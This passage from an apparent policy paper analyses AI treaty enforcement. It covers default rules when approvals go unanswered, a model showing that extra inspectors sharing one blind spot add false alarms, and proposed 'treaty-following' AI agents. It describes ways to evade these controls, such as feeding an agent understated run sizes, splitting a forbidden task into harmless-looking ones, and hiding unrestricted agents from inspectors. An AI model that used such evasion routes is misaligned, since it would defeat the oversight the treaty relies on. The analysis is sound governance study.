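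The choice of default matters more when an agency leaves more applications unanswered, but the share left unanswered doesn't change which default is better. That depends on how common dangerous runs are and how much harm they do. Most people would probably accept losing 99 harmless runs to stop one that might lead to superintelligence, but they might not accept that loss to stop one that could produce a slightly better tool for fraud. A treaty could therefore treat silence as refusal for large runs and as approval for small ones.

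That calculation assumes that officials fail to answer at random, but a developer or government may deliberately prevent an answer. If silence means approval, a developer can flood the agency with applications, and the developer's government can cut the agency's budget. If silence means refusal, a government can hold back another country's companies by telling its own inspector not to reply.

Other decisions in the paper's draft have defaults too, and most of them favour more training or less scrutiny.

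| Decision that nobody takes | What happens in the paper's draft | Who gains from the deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a training run | The run doesn't start | A government that wants to hold back foreign companies |
| Lowering the training limit | The old limit stays, or returns after a 30-day emergency change | Developers whose methods are improving |
| Ordering a challenge inspection | No inspection takes place | Anyone with something to hide |
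| Finding a violation | The council imposes no penalty | The violator |
| Appointing a director-general | The post stays empty | Anyone who likes the current limits |

The chemical weapons treaty handles a divided council better, because a challenge inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on this treaty but reversed that rule by requiring both council members to agree. The treaty's rule still depends on a government requesting an inspection, and none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

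The snapback of sanctions on Iran also made enforcement the default, but Iran was its only target. The United States and China would have to accept a similar rule that applied to themselves, and each would worry that the other might invoke it on false evidence. They might accept automatic inspections more readily than automatic penalties, because an unjustified inspection does less harm.

A default refusal also needs to be enforced, because a company that has the chips could start a large job anyway. Chips that could run such a job only with a current permit would prevent this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls strong enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop.

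### Adding more inspectors

A second inspector helps protect an agreement if the first one fails, but much less if both trained together, use the same tests and look at the same records.

Suppose that one dangerous run in ten uses a trick that fools everybody. Each inspector also misses one in nine of the others, so that each misses 20 percent in total. With *n* inspectors, any of whom can stop a run, the share of dangerous runs that all of them miss is:

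0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^*n*

As *n* grows, this never falls below 10 percent, but false alarms keep rising. The table assumes each inspector wrongly rejects 20 percent of harmless runs, independently of the others.

| Inspectors | Dangerous runs missed, independent errors | Dangerous runs missed, with the shared trick | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two, either can stop a run | 4% | 11% | 36% |
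| Three, any can stop a run | 0.8% | 10% | 49% |
| Five, any can stop a run | 0.03% | 10% | 67% |
| Three, two must agree to stop a run | 10% | 13% | 10% |

If ten of 1,000 runs are dangerous, a second inspector with a veto catches about one more dangerous run and wrongly stops about 158 more harmless ones. Only about one rejection in 40 would then be justified. Governments would soon treat rejections as a nuisance and press the inspectors to withdraw them.

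A majority vote of three inspectors stops half as many harmless runs as a single inspector and still misses fewer dangerous ones. But the United States and China would have to agree on who appoints the third inspector, and each would give up its veto over the other's training runs. They may prefer to keep their vetoes and accept more false alarms.

A more promising way to use extra inspectors is to have each check different evidence. One could read the training code, another could compare the data centre's power use with the declared run, and a third could interview the staff. If a company disguised its code well enough to fool one inspector, two more reading the same code could be fooled too, but the company would still have to account for its power use.

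Inspectors may also take less care when they know somebody else is checking. If two careless inspectors each missed 45 percent of dangerous runs, together they would miss about 20 percent, the same as one good inspector working alone. An AI body could limit this by giving them separate records and not letting either see the other's conclusion before reaching their own.

Duplicating whole organisations is harder to assess. Gray found that the number of competitors in a region made no clear difference to whether an organisation was alive, despite expecting bodies with overlapping jobs to weaken each other by competing for staff. Two AI inspectorates would probably compete harder for staff, because few people have the necessary skills.

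### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Automation could take some decisions away from officials altogether. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build their AI agents to refuse any order that would breach a particular treaty. An AI agent is a system that can carry out a long task by itself after receiving an instruction in ordinary language. The proposal would work roughly as follows:

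1. States negotiate a treaty and agree on the exact text that their agents must follow.
2. Each state configures the agents it uses for military, economic or intelligence work to obey that text.
3. An official gives an agent an order.
4. The agent compares the order, and the actions it would need to take, with the treaty.
5. If it finds a breach, it refuses. Otherwise it carries out the order.

For example, two governments could agree not to attack each other's power grids, or to limit how fast AI systems may carry out AI research. If a minister then ordered a forbidden attack, the AI agents that were supposed to launch it would refuse, without an inspector having to notice the order or a council having to vote. As governments hand more of their work to AI agents, such a treaty would cover more of what they do.

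The proposal covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private companies for later work. This is a large gap because companies train nearly all the leading models.

Somebody also has to interpret the treaty, and the article considers two ways to do this. Agents could apply the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which lawyers read a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words, their context and the treaty's purpose. Or the treaty could set special rules for agents and create a court or arbitration panel to settle disputes.

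The Vienna rules leave plenty of room for disagreement, so an American AI agent and a Chinese one could interpret the same sentence differently if their developers had trained them on different legal texts. A panel could give both the same answer, but its judges would be operators too, and governments could block their appointment, as the United States did at the WTO. Agents would also need a default for questions the panel hadn't answered. Refusing whenever they were unsure might paralyse a government in a crisis, while obeying would give officials a reason to prefer vague treaties.

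Copying also changes the pattern of mistakes. Suppose 1,000 officials each have an independent 1 percent chance of misreading an order. About ten will misread it, and the others may notice. If 1,000 copies of one agent replace them, and the model has a 1 percent chance of misreading the order, usually no copy misreads it, but one time in a hundred they all do. The average number of errors is still ten, but as in the shared-trick problem, the copies fail together, leaving no colleagues who might catch the mistake.

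A dishonest official could also feed an agent false information. An agent required to refuse training runs above 10^24 FLOP might approve a larger run if the official understated its size, or help with ten harmless-looking tasks that together made up a forbidden one. Whoever controls the agents' software updates could also change how all of them interpret the treaty.

The hardest problem is proving that a government uses only treaty-following agents. A government could show inspectors one set of agents and keep another without the restriction. Checking this might require access to military systems, the kind of intrusion the proposal is meant to reduce. The article acknowledges that technical, legal and political obstacles remain. Relying on AI systems to enforce limits on AI is also somewhat circular, since a treaty is most necessary if developers can't yet make those systems do what people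 intend.

Treaty-following agents might therefore be a useful extra check on governments that already want to comply, for example by stopping a junior officer from breaching an agreement by mistake. They are a poor substitute for inspectors when a government wants to cheat.

### Where the remedies conflict

| Remedy | What it spares the operators | What they still have to do | Main way it fails |
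|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | Judging whether a run is dangerous | Measure compute and find hidden chips | Training becomes more efficient |
| Refusal by default | Answering every application | Stop anyone who starts without approval | A government stalls to hurt its rivals |
| Extra inspectors | Dependence on one person | Recruit and pay more experts | One trick fools them all, and false alarms rise |
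| Treaty-following agents | Reviewing each order | Check which agents a state uses, and settle disputes over wording | Every copy makes the same mistake |

Requiring more inspectors to approve each run works badly when the default is refusal. If each inspector fails to answer 10 percent of applications, requiring two signatures leaves 19 percent of runs waiting, and requiring five leaves 41 percent. A body with few competent staff would do better to require two signatures from people who use different methods than to keep adding required signatures.

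AI agents apply a numerical limit more reliably than a vague duty, but they would keep applying it exactly as written after it became outdated, whereas a human inspector might object.

Limiting officials' discretion also conflicts with giving staff the independence that was associated with good performance in Lall's studies. A treaty can reconcile the two by separating different kinds of decision. Staff could be free to investigate, publish and propose lower limits, while the existing limits stayed in force whatever the staff did. An incompetent secretariat would then fail to improve the rules but couldn't abolish them.

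Even a sensible combination becomes less effective over time. Suppose the paper's draft is in force, and then the council deadlocks, the director-general's post falls vacant and the American inspectors go home. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP stop because they need an American signature. Smaller runs continue because they never needed approval, and they become more powerful every year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, then after about two years and seven months a run of 10^22 FLOP can do what took 10^24 FLOP at the start. At the threefold rate, this takes a little over four years.

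Without the automatic schedule, anyone with 16 H100s could by then legally train a model in a week that was as capable as those the treaty was written to prohibit. The schedule would make such runs illegal, but nobody could order a challenge inspection to find them while the council was deadlocked, so the two governments' intelligence services would have to look for them.
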